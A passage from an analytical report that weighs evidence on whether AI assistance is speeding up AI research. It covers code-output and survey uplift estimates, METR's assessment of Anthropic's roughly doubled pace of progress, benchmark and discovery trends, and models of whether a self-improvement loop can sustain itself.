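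It also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is 1. Kwa tried other values and U hardly changed, at 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 2.91 if σ is 2. With a low σ, researchers would move most of the coding time they save to other work, so total code could have grown eightfold only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free up a great deal of time. With a high σ, researchers would spend most of the day coding, so AI would need to make coding only about five times as fast for the same growth.

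The result depends much more on β. Kwa set it to one half because that was roughly the median of the values people thought reasonable when asked, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the formula gives an uplift of 2. If they spent a quarter, it gives about 1.7.

Kwa's other main assumption is that a line of code is worth as much today as it was before. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold growth to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains so much of the growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was only 2.5 times the old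 level. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which people the average covers, since uplift outside research would do less for AI progress.

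Anthropic could help settle the dispute by checking a sample of old and new code for length and usefulness. Until somebody does that, the code figures are good evidence of a substantial uplift but poor evidence that it exceeds a factor of 2.

### Asking the researchers

A survey can cover the whole job, including the parts that produce no code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more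 productive* also questions the figure, and its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR measured value in three ways, one of which was to ask how many copies of the respondent working without AI an employer would need to replace the respondent working with it. The median gains in value were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

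Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, so the lower numbers are the better guide, but they have problems too. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. Answers to two of the three questions should have roughly matched but did not. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

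METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so their estimates may be more realistic, or they may be overcorrecting. METR slightly favors the first explanation.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Claude had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) pointed out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought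 the chance was 40 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, but did not ask the same of those whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that the original report had counted this person as a "no". In the survey, Anthropic also told employees that their answers were a main input to ruling the dangerous capability in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

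The evaluators accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence, such as their own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field after months of public use. They also objected to Anthropic's reasoning because AI could greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction, so showing that AI cannot replace a researcher does not rule out a sharp acceleration in progress. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

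### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial does not rely on people's impressions. The best-known one ran from February to June 2025, and METR (2026) describes both it and its successor. In the first trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

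The slowdown was measured with early-2025 models and is little evidence about those of late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what was measured matters more today, because it is a reason to discount every survey. Nobody knows how large that discount should be, since people may have become better or worse at judging their own gains as the tools changed.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any gain.

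The second trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

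Most of these problems make the gains from AI look smaller, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true acceleration was probably larger than the raw data suggest. The refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that developers believed AI helped them, as the developers in the first trial also did. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Neither trial studied the staff of a leading AI company, who have stronger models and do different work.

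### Testing AI on research tasks

Another approach is to give AI a research task and see how well it does. This measures what AI can do, which limits how much it can help researchers, but not how much it helps them in practice.

The results are most impressive when the goal is fixed and a program can check the answer. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training. On CORE-Bench, where models must reproduce published results from a paper's code and data, success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near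 the maximum fifteen months later.

Claude has also done well on a more open-ended problem. In the project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could reach in about a week. Claude-based agents closed 97 per cent. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers, but the compute cost only about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious limitation because it was meant to improve them.

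Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with this record could be a useful adviser, but a company that always followed its advice would override many good decisions.

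Agents did worse when they had to pursue an open question to the end. In the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites, they stuck with approaches that had clearly failed. OpenAI reports that in everyday use, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. However, they also cite an AI-generated paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, so open-ended work is not entirely beyond AI.

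### From more code to faster progress

AI increases the amount of code researchers produce more than it speeds up the development of better models. Some of the extra code is padding or has little use. The useful code speeds up only some of a researcher's work, so the rest takes up a growing share of the day. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but available compute had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone.

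More research also raises the pace of progress less than proportionally, because progress depends on compute too. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace rises with uplift to the power 0.55, so doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research guesses about 5 in its post on Mythos. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 if the poll's figure is the starting point. Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate.

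The table follows the eightfold growth in code through these steps. The generous column counts every line at full value and uses Greenblatt's rule. The cautious column uses Rush's correction and Anthropic's conversion. The last row is illustrative and assumes that each doubling of uplift multiplies the pace by the same factor.

| | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times | 8 times |
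| Code after correcting for padding and low value | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| Researcher uplift, if coding took half the time | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Pace of progress, with the same compute | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |

The generous column leaves out any help with work other than coding, so it is not an upper limit. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. If the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's poll were accurate, Greenblatt's rule would put the pace at 2.1 times the old one. Yet the Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, said that AI's contribution was still "well short of" a lasting doubling. The poll and the system card are compatible only if respondents exaggerated or uplift speeds up progress much less than Greenblatt supposes.

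Anyone who concludes from "AI writes 80 per cent of the code" that "AI progress has sharply accelerated" skips all of these conversions. Inferring from faster progress that AI is helping researchers more also needs care, because compute is growing too. Kwa estimates that it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule raises the combined research input about 1.6-fold a year even if AI gives researchers no additional help.

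## Whether AI progress itself has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

The *acceleration factor* is the current rate of capability progress in AI models divided by an earlier rate. It differs from uplift, which is about how much work people get done. A company's models could start improving twice as fast because AI helps its researchers, or because of hiring, extra chips or a better training method. Saying that AI has sped up AI progress therefore means claiming both that the pace has risen and that AI raised it. The evidence that the pace has risen is much better than the evidence about why it has.

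### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

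METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything not already public. METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes rate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. These values are estimated by fitting them to the models' benchmark results, so a model can get a score without taking every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 and after October 2025. It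 dated unreleased models by the day most employees could first use them.

| METR's estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

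At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models gained almost as much in one year as they would previously have gained in two. The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Test results do not directly show how much harder the hardest tasks are than the next hardest, so analysts have to assume the size of the gap. The wider the gap they assume, the larger the advance appears when a model masters the hardest tasks. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

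METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own scores the better guide to progress. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

The judgement that the pace has roughly doubled also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Most but not all of the METR team agreed with the judgement. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions leave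 outsiders able to check less of METR's work, but defended them, saying the details have commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

For outsiders, METR's overall judgement is therefore expert testimony. It deserves considerable weight because METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. But it covers only one company, well-specified tasks and about a year of faster progress.

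### A faster trend or one big jump

A single unusually good model can make a year's progress look faster. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 6 points at once, the index rises 21 points that year. That is 1.4 times the usual gain, even if progress before and after the jump is no faster than usual.

Claude Mythos Preview might be such a model. Mowshowitz concedes that one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models weaken that argument because they continue the steeper climb. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, reported in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

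The data still allow for a jump combined with a more modest change in trend. The forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fit well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). The user suspects that progress was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that pace. This is an informal exercise on a handful of points, and dprkay admits that the pattern might be noise, but it shows that the same scores are compatible with quite different histories. If the jump came from moving to a larger family of models, there would be little reason to expect the next year to be as fast.

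The acceleration factor also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and dividing by an unusually low rate makes the factor look larger.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version for its assessment and found a less definite statement. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

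METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2 or how plausible the company found a higher value. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful given the wide uncertainty METR later reported.

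The wording mattered because a doubling caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Neither Anthropic nor METR had a measurement precise enough to show whether the company had reached that doubling. METR's review left open whether the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Measurements from outside the company

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well it predicted later results. They then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test, judging the curves mainly by their predictions for the six months after each cut-off.

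Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For all three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning-model line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upward fit nearly as well, so the data are not enough to tell a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration.

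The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Other work on time horizons also finds that the trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about three and a half months among models released from 2024 onwards, but warns that the choice of coding tasks might explain this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although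 the horizons themselves were much less certain. The estimated doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

These studies support the claim that AI progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, but mostly describe an earlier change than the one METR found at Anthropic. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, within METR's baseline period. The doubling after October 2025 is therefore in addition to at least part of the earlier acceleration, and Epoch AI's data from April 2026 cover only the first months of that doubling.

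Measuring the pace is also getting harder. METR staff concluded this about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models now score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, so comparisons of the newest models depend on a shrinking set of hard tasks.

### Discoveries instead of test scores

Companies can tune a model to a benchmark more easily than to a problem that nobody has solved. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of real discoveries, taking January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

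The clearest acceleration was in finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws attackers can exploit. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. Microsoft's count was rising at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. However, only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 vulnerabilities had any record of AI involvement, compared with at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. Microsoft's increase might be due to unrecorded AI use or to more spending on ordinary security work. It is therefore hard to say how much of the increase AI caused, even though every discovery has a public entry.

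METR found some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, though more papers do not necessarily mean more important results. METR also counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. That count is out of date because, as Patel notes, AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

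The results for algorithms fit less well with the claim that AI is accelerating AI research. METR examined seven long-running series and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The series included the time needed to train the small language model NanoGPT, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of commercial optimisation software. AI had contributed five improvements to NanoGPT training, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and none of its recorded gains were credited to AI.

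METR calls this a puzzle and lists several possible explanations. People may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than for improving public algorithms, or AI may be less effective at some kinds of problem. AI companies may also be making discoveries and keeping them secret, though they have announced a few internal gains. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1 per cent. The volunteers who improve NanoGPT have neither Anthropic's unreleased models nor its chips, so their results are weak evidence about progress inside the company. They are better evidence against the broader claim that access to strong AI speeds up algorithm research everywhere.

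### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80 per cent. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the simplest reading is that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

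In the interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that appears in the published report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

A new training method is a good explanation for the acceleration that Epoch AI found. Reasoning models appeared together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time, so AI assistance can hardly have caused much of the change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent speed-up also came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. METR agrees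 that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure is for October 2026, so applying it to the whole year's progress would overstate AI's contribution.

Tuning models to benchmarks could also raise their scores more than their usefulness. The contrast between WeirdML and Epoch AI's other measures fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with training that gives models real skill in coding and mathematics and little elsewhere. It is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation applies to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic uses mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect those internal scores with public ones, so directly comparing a rise in AECI points with a rise on Epoch AI's public scale can mislead.

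Higher spending is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026, and more revenue means more money for compute. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total, and this can raise the industry's growth rate even if no single company grows faster than before. High but steady growth at Anthropic would therefore not explain why its models began to improve faster, because that would require the growth of its inputs to rise.

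Training runs kept growing, but METR used Anthropic's internal figures to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress. The finding does not cover experimental compute. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. A shift of chips towards capabilities research could have sped up progress without any help from AI.

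### Does the size of the uplift fit?

If AI has caused most of a doubling, it must be helping researchers a great deal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much, and the result can be compared with the measurements of uplift. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of the old growth in capability. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithmic half has to triple for the total to double:

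0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If labour and experiments matter equally for algorithmic progress and experimental compute gets no extra boost, tripling the pace takes a ninefold uplift in labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra allows for a range and estimates an uplift of about 4 to 9. Sustaining the faster pace takes more, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the final estimate is about 10. Greenblatt's rule gave only 3.5 for a doubling because it covers only the pace of software progress.

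Cotra notes that the result agrees well with an informal poll in October, in which Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. Most earlier estimates of uplift were about 4 or lower, though they concerned weaker models. On the same assumptions, an uplift of 4 would double the pace of algorithmic progress but raise the overall pace to only 1.5 times its earlier rate, halfway to a doubling. So either AI's help grew enormously during 2026, or other inputs contributed more than METR's 80 per cent allows.

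Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for experimental compute. Once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its experimental compute to match, the rate of progress doubles. With the extra labour alone, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Splitting the credit by the exponents gives AI 55 per cent of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent puts AI's direct contribution at 44 per cent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

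The argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its experimental compute that much. Anthropic had an incentive to do so, but that doesn't prove it did, and chips may have been too scarce or too expensive. Tadepalli's figure also doesn't strictly contradict METR's, because the two can use the word "cause" differently. If AI made experiments more worthwhile and Anthropic bought chips in response, AI indirectly caused the gains from those chips too. But a company with a fixed stock of chips would have gained only the part that came from labour.

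## Whether the present speed-up can sustain itself

Even if METR is right that AI has caused most of a near doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, the faster pace could fade. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and its help then stopped growing, progress would be fast at first, but the researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. The pace would gradually fall back towards what growth in staff and chips can support. The speed-up can sustain itself without more staff or chips only if each improvement in the models adds enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

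### The three-part condition

Cunningham and colleagues test this by going once around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity and multiply the results. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

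The return to research is similar to r, except that research effort here includes experimental compute and the cost of running AI researchers as well as human labour. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff and compute at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

They put the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, which adds about 4.5 points. Choosing a different scale would change the 6.5 but not the product of the three factors.

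There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large the response would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the speed-up to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

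To see whether recent models met that standard, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The two models are 16 points apart. If uplift rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff poll suggests, the gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. The condition was not met, even with an uplift figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

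Multiplying the three factors, 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, gives 0.56 when unrounded values are used. This report extends their calculation. One extra point of capability eventually leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on. The total is about 2.3 points, so a loop that cannot sustain itself can still more than double whatever growing staff and compute contribute. With a product of 0.5, it would exactly double the pace for as long as those outside inputs kept growing at their old rates. Anthropic's staff and chips were growing throughout the period METR studied, so a lasting doubling there would be compatible with a loop well short of sustaining itself.

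### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and the estimates they cite leave open whether the speed-up can sustain itself. The table shows additional calculations that are not among their results. These vary the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency and the size of the uplift, and keep everything else unchanged.

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Uplift over 16 points | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point | Product |
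|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 4 times | 13% | 9% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times, for labour only | 7% | 5% | 0.65 |

The threefold estimate covers only pre-training. Estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold growth, the loop would already sustain itself with a fourfold uplift, but not with a twofold one.

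The last row accounts for experiments, which the 9 per cent figure leaves out. A fourfold uplift means that people get four times as much done, but research effort also includes experiments, and AI does not multiply those in the same way. If effort rises with labour to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift raises it only 2.1-fold. The product then falls below 1 even with tenfold growth in efficiency. One row out of six therefore meets the condition, and it combines high estimates of algorithmic progress and uplift with no allowance for experiments.

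However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's informal polls suggest the same. If uplift really rose from 4 in March 2026 to 12 in October, the 15 per cent condition was met over those months as long as the models gained fewer than about seven points. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic scores its unreleased models on its own version of the index.

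Spending on inference could move the result in either direction. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calibration because they don't know how much of the research budget goes to such inference. If it is a large part, research inputs have been growing faster than threefold a year, and the return to research is lower than it looks. If inputs grew fivefold, the threshold would be 11 per cent even with tenfold growth in efficiency, above the 9 per cent observed.

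A company that spends more of its budget on AI researchers also gains more when those researchers improve. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company divides its budget efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of the budget spent on inference multiplied by the value of a more capable model relative to extra copies. Older estimates put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, meaning that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. At 0.3, inference would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and at 0.15 any share below 100 per cent would fall short. These estimates come from different tasks and older models, so they give only weak reason to doubt that the speed-up can sustain itself. By the same formula, a rapid shift of spending towards AI labour could strengthen the loop even if models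 improved no faster than before.

The calibration also omits two feedback loops. AI can reduce the compute needed to run models, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, though METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests extra agent effort soon stops producing gains. Better models also bring in revenue that the company can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second loop to be slower, but it could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone could not.

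The calibration dates from September 2026, before METR's report. Davidson has since reassessed each step in a similar chain. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed, because labour rose so much while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort. METR's result is evidence against the view that labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it does not test the more moderate view that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way".

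Doubting that AI caused the speed-up does not necessarily weaken the case for a strong loop. If AI added less labour than METR thinks and other inputs did not grow faster either, then each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the link between research effort and progress. Davidson notes that a surge in hiring or experimental compute would instead explain the faster progress without strengthening any link.

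### Growth spurts and low ceilings

The three factors change as algorithms improve, so a product that is above 1 now may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think will likely cause growth spurts.

In the earlier example of two processes, only one of which AI can improve, the speed-up fades quickly. If each process starts out using half the compute and AI keeps halving what the improvable one needs, total use falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. The first halving raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent, the second by 20 per cent and the third by 11 per cent. The improvable process's share of total compute falls from a half to a third after one halving and a fifth after two. The strength of the loop falls in the same proportion, so a product of 1.4 at the start would be below 1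 after the first halving.

A spurt also ends if an algorithm nears its natural limit, as when software can double its efficiency only once. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, one doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points, which is also the most the spurt in the two-process example could add. A series of such spurts could still keep progress fast for years if AI kept finding new processes to improve.

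Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster or getting more out of a finished model. Testing a new model design takes far more. It would help to know which kind of improvement accounts for the speed-up at Anthropic, but the company redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

### When only narrow capabilities accelerate

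The three-part condition concerns only narrow capability, the kind that improves algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capability does not contribute to the loop. Broad capability accelerates only if each further gain in efficiency keeps raising it enough.

Progress can slow in most of the economy while the self-improvement loop accelerates. In an invented example, algorithmic efficiency doubles in four months, then in three, then in two. Each doubling adds four points of narrow capability, which therefore rises by 1 point a month, then 1.3, then 2. The same doublings add four, two and then one point of broad capability, perhaps because data for other fields run short, so broad capability rises by 1 point a month, then 0.7, then 0.5.

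The division is less sharp in practice, since a narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming. It could also spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every field. But AI researchers might instead remain good at measurable improvements and poor at finding such breakthroughs. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

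### Which growth rates to measure

Cunningham and colleagues combine everything a better model adds to research into one response. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) splits that response into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The usual formula adds the two together, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one.

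In Tadepalli's model, neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks left to people eventually hold everything up. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work without gaining any researchers. An explosion on fixed chips needs both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

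capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

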